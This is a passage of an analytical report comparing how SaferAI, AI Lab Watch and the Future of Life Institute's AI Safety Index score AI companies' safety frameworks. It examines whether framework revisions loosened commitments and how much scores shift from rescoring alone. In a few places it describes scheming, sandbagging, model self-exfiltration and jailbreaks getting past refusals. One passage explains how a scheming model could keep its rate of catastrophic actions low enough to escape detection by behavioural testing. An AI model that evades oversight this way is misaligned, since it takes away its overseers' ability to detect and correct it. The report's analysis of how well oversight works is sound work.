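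| AI that speeds up AI research | Faster than 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x" | Faster than "historical rates" | Risk thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Competitors | No provision | Risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment | Risk tolerance |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

The fourth row is a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pause when rivals do not apply a similar one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also had one. If several companies have such clauses, each can cite the others' lack of similar safeguards to justify relaxing its own, and the shared standard falls even though no company decides to lower it. Stelling and colleagues raise this worry, but they also report the argument of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds put careful companies at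 a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Some of the losses barely affect the scores. After the revision, Google DeepMind got 75% for monitoring its safeguards, the best of all twelve companies, and Stelling and colleagues support that score by quoting the same sentence they criticise in the comparison. The only possible scores above 75% are 90% and 100%, so replacing "will" with "may" and deleting the list of evidence lowered the score on this one criterion by at most 25 points. Google DeepMind's overall score was 20% in July 2025 and again in the March 2026 version of the paper, after all five changes.

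Stelling and colleagues say the changes are hard to interpret because a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, or may have learned that an old benchmark was badly chosen. Neither company published a detailed rationale for them. The paper contrasts this with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the unilateral pause but came with a long public explanation. SaferAI's scores for Anthropic in the paper are still for version 2.2.

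### How much scores move when the policy stays the same

SaferAI's own figures allow a rough check on whether such differences are meaningful. The July 2025 sheets and the later paper score the same companies on the same numbered criteria. Anthropic published no new framework between May 2025 and February 2026, so any difference between its scores in the sheets and in the paper comes from the scoring.

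The sheets are probably from an earlier pass than the percentages SaferAI announced that month. Meta has 33% for risk identification, 36% for risk analysis and 15% for governance, so an overall score of 22% would require about 4% for risk treatment, but the paper gives Meta 20%.

Among ten of Anthropic's criteria, seven had the same score in the paper and three had a different one. The ten are the two criteria on known risks, three on risk tolerance, the four on decision-making and the one on having an executive risk officer.

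| Criterion | July 2025 sheets | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying which risks it leaves out | 10% | 25% |
| Naming an owner for each key risk | 25% | 50% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 75% | 50% |

Two of these are in the decision-making group and cancel out exactly, so Anthropic scores 44% there both times. If all 65 criteria behaved like these ten, with independent errors and equal weights, a company's overall score would typically shift by about 1.5 points from one pass to the next. The real weights are unequal, which makes the figure somewhat larger. Ten criteria from one company are a small sample, but the estimate suggests that a change of one or two points, such as Anthropic's fall from 35% to 34% or xAI's from 18% to 17%, need not reflect a change in the policy.

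OpenAI's scores moved more. OpenAI did not revise its April 2025 framework that year, yet its score for known risks rose from 30% in the July sheet to 63% in December, which adds more than 3 points to the overall score. Its risk analysis score fell from 34% to 25% over the same period, which takes away more than 2. An overall score can stay steady while the scores behind it swing widely, so a change in a single criterion may not show the direction of a revision.

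xAI's escalation procedures are a case in point. Its score there fell from 75% to 50% after the August revision, and Stelling and colleagues attribute this to the weaker wording. But Anthropic fell from 75% to 50% on the same criterion without changing its policy. The weaker wording at xAI is real, since anyone can compare the two texts, but the 25-point drop is no larger than what SaferAI's own rescoring produced elsewhere.

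SaferAI also reworded some of its criteria, despite the paper's statement that it would "keep our methodology fixed". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), one criterion requires a company to define its risk tolerance at least in words for "most" risks, while the paper's version requires "all". Meta's score on it fell from 90% to 75% and xAI's from 90% to 50%, while the other three companies' scores did not change. xAI also lost all its marks for expressing its tolerance in numbers, so its score for setting a risk tolerance dropped from 57% to 13%, which lowered its total by almost 4 points. The paper's list of xAI's weakened commitments doesn't mention risk tolerance. The August text, the stricter wording and a second reading by SaferAI could each have contributed to the drop, and no published information shows how much each did.

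To separate the effect of policy revisions from changes in measurement, the companies that did not rewrite their policies can serve as a comparison group. Their scores fell because of changes in measurement, which presumably affected Google DeepMind and xAI, the companies that did revise, in much the same way. Only a larger fall at those two would suggest that the revisions also lowered their scores.

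| | New framework between the two scorings | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, March 2026 | Risk analysis, July 2025 | Risk analysis, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 48% | 49% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | None | 38% | 35% | 34% | 28% |
| Meta | Version 1.1 only | 15% | 15% | 36% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 | 16% | 11% | 31% | 21% |
| xAI | Final version | 23% | 16% | 31% | 21% |

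All five companies' risk analysis scores fell, including those of the two whose texts were unchanged, so most of the drop must come from stricter scoring. Google DeepMind and xAI each lost 10 points, while the other three lost about 7 on average. The gap is clearer in governance, where the other three hardly moved on average and Google DeepMind and xAI lost 5 and 7 points. That fits the textual changes, since Google DeepMind deleted the names of its councils and xAI made its notification and audit promises optional. The governance scores are uncertain, because another passage of the March version gives OpenAI 39%, Google DeepMind 12% and xAI 19%. Even with those figures, Google DeepMind and xAI each lost about 4 points, while OpenAI gained 1.

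The extra losses in these two parts total roughly 2 points of each company's overall score. That is about the size of the noise, and gains elsewhere completely hid Google DeepMind's loss. The direction of the change is still more credible than its size, because the comparison group and the two versions of each text indicate that both revisions loosened commitments.

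## AI Lab Watch: one analyst's scores and written verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman replaced the whole AI Lab Watch scorecard in May 2025 and stopped updating the new one that September, so his percentage scores can't show whether companies' revisions tightened or loosened their policies. But he also wrote posts comparing the old and new text of several revisions as they came out, and those are more useful here than the scores.

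### The scorecard of 2024

Stein-Perlman launched the project on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed actions a developer could take to make its AI safer, then checked which developers had taken them. The categories of action included deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance, alignment research and scalable alignment, which means supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors.

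Readers soon disputed the weights. By one reader's count, about 30% of the points for internal governance came from whistleblower policies and another 20% from not using non-disparagement agreements. The same reader thought the scorecard focused too much on AI escaping human control. He was also surprised that Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment, since it had promised the White House to test its models. Another reader asked whether OpenAI's alignment score should fall to zero now that its Superalignment team was gone. That change would have been reasonable, but unrelated to the text of OpenAI's safety framework.

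### The replacement of May 2025

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced that he had redone the content from scratch. The table gives the weights and four companies' scores on 13 July 2025, as AI Lab Watch (2025) published them.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
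| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |

xAI and Microsoft each had 3% overall, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 1%. Scheming means that a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures in order to gain power.

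None of the seven categories is for the published framework, so revising it can change a company's total only through criteria within those categories. A good part of each total comes from safety research, and a company could rewrite its framework completely without affecting those points. Anthropic's 68% for safety research, at a weight of 14%, contributes 9.5 of its 27 points, and Meta's research score contributes almost 4 of its 5.

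The choice of categories also affects the scores substantially, even when companies' conduct stays the same. If the research category were removed and the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Anthropic would drop from 27% to 21%, Google DeepMind from 21% to 15% and OpenAI from 17% to 14%. Meta would drop to about 1%, behind xAI.

Stein-Perlman also changed the categories between the two scorecards. He removed the one for internal governance and added one for scheming, which carries a fifth of the total weight. The security category now concerns whether a company is preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. He published no scores for the companies' 2024 practices on the 2025 criteria, so readers can't tell how much of a change in score came from company policy and how much from the new criteria. Microsoft scored 1%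 for risk assessment on both scorecards, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that its practices stayed the same.

Even within the new scorecard, a one-point change means little. Google DeepMind scored 21% in July and 20% in the figures that Stelling and colleagues cite. In 2024, Stein-Perlman noticed that his site rounded down, which made some overall scores a point lower than in his spreadsheet.

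### Do the percentages mean anything?

Stein-Perlman wrote on the scorecard, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the weights and the scores on particular criteria largely judgment calls. When he announced the new version, he said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, and he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute he knew of. A designer of the site added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts, usually the categories where companies differ most or where a score is very high or low.

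Another reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered him. The launch post suggests that 100% means taking every action on the list, though Stein-Perlman says the list isn't exhaustive. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because two companies with 37% may have taken entirely different actions, and the figure depends on how Stein-Perlman weighted them. The designer's defence works for comparing companies on one date, but not for comparing scores from different dates.

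### His verdict on Anthropic's October 2024 policy

Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) appeared the day version 2.0 of the policy came out, eight days before SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score. He accepted replacing a list of safeguards with an argument that the safeguards suffice, because the right ones are hard to work out in advance. But he thought this made the procedure for checking the argument much more important, and he wanted strong outside auditing because the procedure relied on little more than the decision of two executives.

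An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body could yet carry out such an audit. A METR employee agreed that METR had limited capacity, but said the bigger obstacle was how much access and information companies were willing to give. If so, Anthropic could have promised more than it did.

Stein-Perlman also compared Anthropic's 5–10% estimate for security staffing with the company's statement five months earlier that around 8% of its employees already worked in security-related areas. The estimate therefore did not require Anthropic to hire anyone.

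Stein-Perlman changed his mind on two points, and both changes are visible in the post and its comments. He first found the new security standard too vague, but after a reader objected, he decided that fixing specific measures in advance would waste resources. He had also accused Anthropic of misdescribing its old autonomy threshold in an earlier test report. Readers checked version 1.0 of the policy and found that Anthropic had described the tasks in the appendix as examples and placeholders that it would almost certainly change. Stein-Perlman apologised and kept the mistaken passage in a footnote. The placeholder wording also weakens SaferAI's main example of lost precision, since the old 50% pass mark applied to tasks that Anthropic had never finalised.

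### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework is stricter than the beta in some places and looser in others. The judgments in the table's last column cover only the text, not what OpenAI did in practice.

| Topic | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Left to usage rules and monitoring | Looser |
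| Biology and chemistry, High | Helps an expert create a new threat, or a beginner create any | Helps a beginner create a known threat | Looser |
| Hacking, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects | Does so in many hardened critical systems | Tighter |
| Model copies itself or escapes | Critical | Studied, with no threshold yet | Looser |
| Model with Critical capabilities | Development continues if safeguards bring the risk down to High | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter |
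| Misaligned model | One sentence | Safeguards before large-scale internal use, if hacking ability is High | Tighter |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted | Looser |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Given lower priority | Looser |
| Weaker safeguards at a rival | No provision | Can justify lower requirements | Looser |

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five tests. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion failed these tests, and five other capabilities became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels. These categories include nuclear weapons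 and sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

OpenAI's old and new release rules are closer than Fortune (2025) made them sound. Fortune presented the change as a retreat, from ruling out the release of any model above "medium" risk to considering the release of "high risk" models with safeguards. But in the beta, OpenAI applied the "medium" limit to the score after safeguards, so it could already release a highly capable model once safeguards had lowered its score to that level.

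The bigger change was in how OpenAI would judge whether its safeguards work. Under the beta, it would rerun the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses dangerous requests scores poorly on those tests, even if a simple jailbreak gets past the refusals. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed and promised to assess each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how much effort red-teamers need to break it. Stein-Perlman agreed that the old method was totally inadequate.

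OpenAI's version 2 replaces a bad test with a better kind of test, but drops the clear pass mark. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI described this as a stronger requirement in its announcement. Stein-Perlman called it super vague, because anyone would want to sufficiently minimize the risk from any dangerous capability.

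The clause on rivals applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had done so, but left out these conditions.

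The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already created by other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's carelessness could therefore weaken the safeguards required for an ordinary release without OpenAI ever invoking the clause.

### "Clearly better", with 2% for scheming

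On his newsletter, ailabwatch, Stein-Perlman judged Version 2 better than the beta, mainly because it addressed misaligned models inside the company. The beta had required only dependable evidence that a model would not start "critical"-level tasks unless someone told it to. Version 2 lists five arguments OpenAI could make that a model is safe: it can't carry out such tasks on its own, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems oversee it well, or it lacks the access to do harm. One may be enough for a given risk.

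He worried most about the second and third arguments, because OpenAI planned to support them largely by watching how models behave. If, to use invented figures, a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing, but a million tasks in real use would be expected to produce about ten catastrophes. A scheming model could keep its rate low on purpose. He also objected that only High hacking ability clearly triggers these safeguards, and wanted a high ability to speed up AI research to trigger them too.

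In July 2025, three months after the revision, OpenAI scored 2% for preventing scheming, the same as DeepSeek, which had no safety framework. Scores can't go below zero, so the revision can have added at most 2 points in this category, or about 0.4 points overall. The improvement that Stein-Perlman put first in his written verdict therefore barely affects his scorecard, which shows where OpenAI stood after the revision but not how little it had before.

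Stein-Perlman could also consider whether a company had kept the promises it was deleting. OpenAI had promised independent audits of its test results, and tests on versions of its models specially trained for misuse. He said OpenAI ignored both promises, so he called the new wording on outside testing "weaker but more honest". SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so it can't make that distinction. SaferAI also marked OpenAI down for having no search for unknown kinds of risk, but Stein-Perlman was glad OpenAI had dropped the search, because he thought it had never made sense and OpenAI had never done it.

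But if a rater takes his view and excuses a company for deleting any promise it has broken, the company can improve its standing by breaking promises and then deleting them. Even if OpenAI ignored the audit clause, outsiders could cite it when criticizing the company.

### The cost of relying on one person

Stein-Perlman openly states the opinions that affect his verdicts. He thinks a responsible developer shouldn't pause unilaterally, but should explain its situation and the risks in public. That helps explain why he welcomed OpenAI's clause on rivals. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors, but he thought the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Someone who believes a developer should stop when its safeguards fall short would see the same clause as simply a loosening of the policy.

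The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, judged the revision more harshly. He strongly disagreed with limiting the framework to specific, measurable threats that pass all five tests, and with treating several layers of ordinary safeguards as enough for High and perhaps even Critical capabilities. Stein-Perlman touched on the second point when he criticised the safeguards against misaligned models, but he treated the narrower list of threats mostly as an improvement or a side issue. Someone who read only Stein-Perlman would have concluded that the revision was a step forward, but might well have concluded the opposite from thezvi alone. A panel would show how common each view was.

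One person's coverage is also limited. Between May 2024 and June 2025, Stein-Perlman published newsletter posts on Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's, but none with a title about Google DeepMind's, although the company replaced its framework in February 2025. His only comment on Google DeepMind is a remark in the OpenAI post that other companies' frameworks are quite inadequate too, which doesn't show whether they were getting stronger or weaker. He had stopped updating the scorecard by the time Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published seven framework versions between January and July 2026, so it covers none of them.

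## Four editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

Unlike AI Lab Watch, which depends on one analyst, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks a panel of experts to grade the big AI companies. The panel has done so four times, in December 2024, July 2025 (the Summer 2025 edition), December 2025 (Winter 2025) and July 2026 (Summer 2026). FLI's best evidence on revisions comes from the last two editions, because they used the same indicators for safety frameworks. Between them, the panel raised its frameworks grade by one step for Anthropic and Meta, lowered it by one step for Google DeepMind and xAI, and left OpenAI's unchanged. Grades also changed by one step at companies that had not revised anything, so these changes are weak evidence about any single revision.

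As of October 2026, the July 2026 edition is the latest and appears first on the Future of Life Institute's index page. If the institute keeps to its twice-yearly schedule, a fifth edition will come around December.

### From evidence file to letter grade

FLI's staff first compile grading sheets, which record the evidence on each company for every indicator. An indicator is a single practice or result, such as whether the company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The staff prefer companies' own documents, but they also use investigative journalism and the companies' answers to a survey. Since Winter 2025 the sheets have also summarised Chinese regulation and the European Union's Code of Practice, and in Summer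 2026 FLI added American state laws. FLI tells the panel to treat these rules as background, not as a rubric.

The experts then grade only the domains that match their expertise. Each expert gives a company one letter grade per domain and can add a short justification. FLI supplies a scale with absolute standards, so a company can't earn a B just by being better than its rivals. FLI publishes the average grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

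Experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute quoted a reviewer who put most weight on risk treatment and governance, because if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". This weighting can change the grade considerably. Suppose, hypothetically, that two experts agree a framework deserves a B (3.0) for identifying and analysing risks and a D (1.0) for treating and governing them. If one expert weights all four parts equally, the framework gets 2.0, a C. If the other gives treatment and governance 80% of the weight, it gets 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.4, a D+.

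FLI converts the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and a B+ 3.3, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. For Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute published every domain score, so anyone can redo the sum. This is OpenAI's, with its safety framework third:

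(3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) / 6 = 2.31

FLI then converts the average back to a letter by rounding down, so any average from 2.30 to just under 2.70 is a C+. It doesn't state this rule, but the domain tables in both 2025 editions fit it. The web version of the Summer 2026 edition describes a scale of whole letters, with 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B. That can't be the scale FLI used, because it has no C+.

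### Panels, indicators and survey replies

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had the longest list of indicators and the fewest companies.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 7: the same and DeepSeek | 8: the same and Alibaba Cloud | 9: the same and Mistral |
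| Panel | 7: Bengio, Kasirzadeh, Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell | 6: Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell | 8: Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Li, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell, Zeng | 7: Krueger, Li, Maharaj, Revanur, Russell, Trager, Zeng |
| Survey replies | No count in FLI's summary | 3 of 7: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 5 of 8: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 5 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

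Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same Chinese developer, which FLI lists under the newer name from Winter 2025.

Four people sat on all four panels. Stuart Russell and David Krueger are computer scientists who work on keeping advanced AI under control, Tegan Maharaj leads a lab on ecological risk and responsible AI, and Sneha Revanur founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition for lack of time, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh paused participation because of a family emergency. Dylan Hadfield-Menell replaced Bengio, and Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in Winter 2025.

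The Summer 2026 panel changed more than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested. FLI called it "largely unchanged" and thanked Robert Trager, an expert on international AI governance at Oxford, for joining, but did not mention that Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer on it. FLI doesn't disclose who graded which domain, but Newman may well have graded safety frameworks, since she runs an AI security programme at Berkeley and works on AI risk standards. Trager may have graded them too.

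Several panelists are known for their concern about extreme risks. When the first edition came out, Russell said through the Future of Life Institute that nothing the companies were doing gave "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". A panel that wants such guarantees will give low grades. This strictness doesn't bias a comparison between editions if the same people apply the same standard each time, but it makes changes in the panel's membership matter more.

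### The grades

The first table shows overall grades and scores. An empty cell means FLI did not grade the company in that edition.

| Overall | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
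| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

The second has the grades for the Safety Frameworks domain alone, with domain scores for the two 2025 editions.

| Safety Frameworks | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
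|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C (2.00) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | F | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | F | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D |
| Z.ai | F | F (0) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| DeepSeek | | F (0) | F (0.55) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | F (0.55) | D- |
| Mistral | | | | F |

Every company in the first edition has a higher grade in the frameworks table now than in 2024. These increases don't necessarily mean that the policies have improved a lot, because Z.ai's grade rose too, even though it has never published a framework.

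### How letters mislead

OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in Summer 2026 because its score, which had been only 0.01 above the boundary, dropped by 0.03 to 2.28. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud had larger drops, of 0.07 and 0.11, but kept their grades of C and D-. The tables in FLI's report give OpenAI a C with a downward arrow, but the text above the results table still lists 2.28 as a C+.

Something similar happened in Summer 2025, when FLI wrote that OpenAI's deteriorating safety culture had led to "a grade drop to an F" for existential safety. Reviewers did criticise OpenAI for losing safety researchers, but its score of 0.67 in that domain was only 0.03 below the minimum for a D-.

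A company can move up the rankings because other companies' scores fall. FLI reports that Meta climbed from sixth place in Winter 2025 to fourth in Summer 2026, and Meta's score rose by 0.22. But only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025, and xAI and Z.ai, which had held fourth and fifth place, both fell below 0.90 in Summer 2026. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10.

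A small change in the score need not mean that the panel as a whole changed its mind. Neighbouring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except at the bottom, where the step from D- to F is 0.7. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company by one step:

0.3 / 5 = 0.06 off the domain score

0.06 / 6 = 0.01 off the overall score

If one reviewer lowers a company's grade in one domain by a step of 0.4, the company's overall score falls by about 0.013. Anthropic's drop from 2.67 to 2.66 is roughly that size. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 is equivalent to two or three such changes, and two or three in the other direction would have restored its C+.

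The figure of five reviewers is an assumption, since FLI doesn't publish how many graded each domain, but the number can be narrowed down from the published scores. Each letter grade is worth a number with one decimal place, so the sum of the grades can't have more than one. In Winter 2025 Anthropic's frameworks score was 2.65, which would require five reviewers' grades to add up to 13.25, so there can't have been five. Three and seven are ruled out the same way, and FLI required at least three grades per domain in that edition, so four, six or all eight panelists must have graded that domain. If one reviewer changes one domain grade by one step, the overall score moves by 0.013 to 0.017 with four reviewers and by less than 0.01 with eight. The Summer 2025 report states no minimum number of grades, and its frameworks scores would fit as few as two reviewers.

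Replacing a panelist can change a company's score more than a returning panelist changing their mind. On a panel of five, a new member who grades one step lower than their predecessor in all six domains lowers the overall score by 0.06 to 0.08. Google DeepMind's score fell by about that much between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, when two panelists left and one joined. Nobody outside FLI can tell whether the new panel caused the fall.

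### The overall grade is a poor guide to frameworks

Safety Frameworks is one of six equally weighted domains, so it has little effect on the overall grade. If the panel had given OpenAI a 0 for its framework in Winter 2025, as if it had no policy, its overall score would have fallen from 2.31 to 1.89. OpenAI would still have received a C- and placed third.

Grade changes in different domains can also cancel out. Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 in Summer 2026, even though its risk assessment grade dropped from a B (3.18) to a C+, a loss of at least 0.48. Higher grades in four other domains, including frameworks, offset nearly all of that loss.

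The overall scores of the last two editions can't be compared directly, because FLI added two indicators to Current Harms in 2026. One covers serious safety incidents and the company's response, and the other covers military use of the company's AI. For both, the panel graded evidence it had not formally graded before, such as lawsuits over users' suicides and Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. Four of the domain's other seven indicators are benchmark results, which can change whenever a company releases a new model.

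Leaving Current Harms out of the average gives a fairer comparison. FLI published no domain scores in 2026, but the letters limit them to narrow ranges. Anthropic's six domain scores must add up to about 15.96 (6 × 2.66), and a B- for current harms lies between 2.7 and 3.0, so the other five average between 2.59 and 2.66. The same calculation for four companies gives:

| | Without Current Harms, Winter 2025 | Without Current Harms, Summer 2026 | Change | Change in published overall score |
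|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.72 | 2.59 to 2.66 | −0.06 to −0.14 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.42 | 2.27 to 2.34 | −0.08 to −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.07 | 1.95 to 2.02 | −0.05 to −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.38 to 1.45 | +0.33 to +0.40 | +0.22 |

The published scores therefore understate how much Anthropic and OpenAI lost on the five comparable domains and how much Meta gained. The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, got better grades for current harms than before, so the harms indicators that FLI added did not lower their scores.

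Two of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain record whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that FLI issued in October 2025. A company can therefore lose marks for not cooperating with FLI, whatever its safety framework contains, and those marks also affect its overall grade.

### What FLI takes from SaferAI

The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain are the four parts of SaferAI's 2025 rubric: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. In Summer 2025, FLI wrote that the domain "imports SaferAI's in-depth assessment". The indicator sheets it posted that month included SaferAI's percentages, so the reviewers probably saw SaferAI's scores before giving their own. In Winter 2025, FLI said it drew on SaferAI's indicators and left all scoring to the reviewers. It kept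 that arrangement in Summer 2026, when SaferAI also shared its underlying evidence.

SaferAI and FLI's panel did agree in July 2025. SaferAI rated Anthropic and OpenAI well above Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the panel gave Anthropic 2.15, OpenAI 2.00 and the other three 1.50 each. Because the panel worked from SaferAI's headings and evidence, their agreement adds little to SaferAI's result.

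Disagreement between FLI and SaferAI is more informative. By Winter 2025, FLI's panel scored Google DeepMind at 2.45, well above Meta's 1.62, while SaferAI still rated Meta slightly higher. Google DeepMind had published version 3.0 of its framework between ratings. FLI's reviewers praised it for covering harmful manipulation and misalignment, and for early-warning tests that leave a safety buffer. SaferAI's researchers marked it down for losing detail. The two verdicts are compatible because a framework can cover more risks in less detail. Whether the revision counts as an improvement depends on whether a rater cares more about scope or precision.

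The panel also gives credit for things outside the published text. In Summer 2026, reviewers slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams. They also gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments, whereas SaferAI's method gives such companies none.

### Do stable indicators make the editions comparable?

FLI argues that keeping its indicators "largely stable across iterations" lets it track how each company's practices develop. This claim is more accurate for some pairs of editions than for others.

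FLI made no such claim for the first two editions. Between December 2024 and Summer 2025, it cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, shortened the survey and changed the panel. Anthropic's frameworks grade rose from a D+ to a C, a gain of at least 0.45 points, though the company had made only two small revisions since October 2024. OpenAI gained at least 1.0 points after rewriting its framework in April 2025, but it is unclear how much of that came from the rewrite. Only Meta and xAI clearly improved. Both went from an F to a D+ after publishing their first frameworks, and having a policy would score higher than having none on any reasonable rubric.

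FLI said its Winter 2025 edition kept 32 of 34 indicators, but by its own lists it kept 31 of the 33 in the Summer 2025 edition. It dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and added four indicators. It also moved the indicator on lobbying from Governance and Accountability to Information Sharing, and governance scores changed in the directions one would expect from that move. In Summer 2025 reviewers had marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against AI laws and credited Anthropic and xAI's chief executive for supporting such laws. In Winter 2025 the governance score rose by 0.84 for OpenAI, 0.80 for Google DeepMind and 0.43 for Meta, and fell by 0.88 for Anthropic and 0.65 for xAI. The move can't account for all of this, because other things also changed, such as OpenAI's corporate structure and who answered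 the survey.

The four frameworks indicators did stay the same that time, yet the scores jumped at companies whose policies had not changed.

| Safety Frameworks | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Change | New framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.15 | 2.65 | +0.50 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 2.55 | +0.55 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1.50 | 2.45 | +0.95 | Version 3.0 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.62 | +0.12 | Version 1.1 |
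| xAI | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | Final version |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0.88 | +0.88 | Has no framework |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.55 | +0.55 | Has no framework |

The clearest case is OpenAI, whose score rose by 0.55 even though it had the same framework and answered the survey both times. Two new panelists, the added background on regulation and the panel's freedom to weight indicators could all have contributed. If the panel had become about 0.5 more generous to every company, Google DeepMind's revision would account for a gain of roughly 0.4, and Meta and xAI would have lost 0.4 to 0.5 relative to the rest. Those losses fit poorly with FLI's praise of Meta and xAI for "meaningful steps" on their frameworks, but they agree with SaferAI's finding that xAI's final version was looser than its draft. The panel may not have become equally generous to every company, so these figures are only a rough correction.

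FLI's claim is strongest for the period from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, because all 35 indicators were kept and the two new ones were outside the frameworks domain. The 2026 letter grades again put bounds on how much each score can have changed.

| Safety Frameworks | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Possible change in score | New framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.65 | B- | +0.05 to +0.35 | Versions 3.0 to 3.3 |
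| OpenAI | 2.55 | C+ | −0.25 to +0.15 | None |
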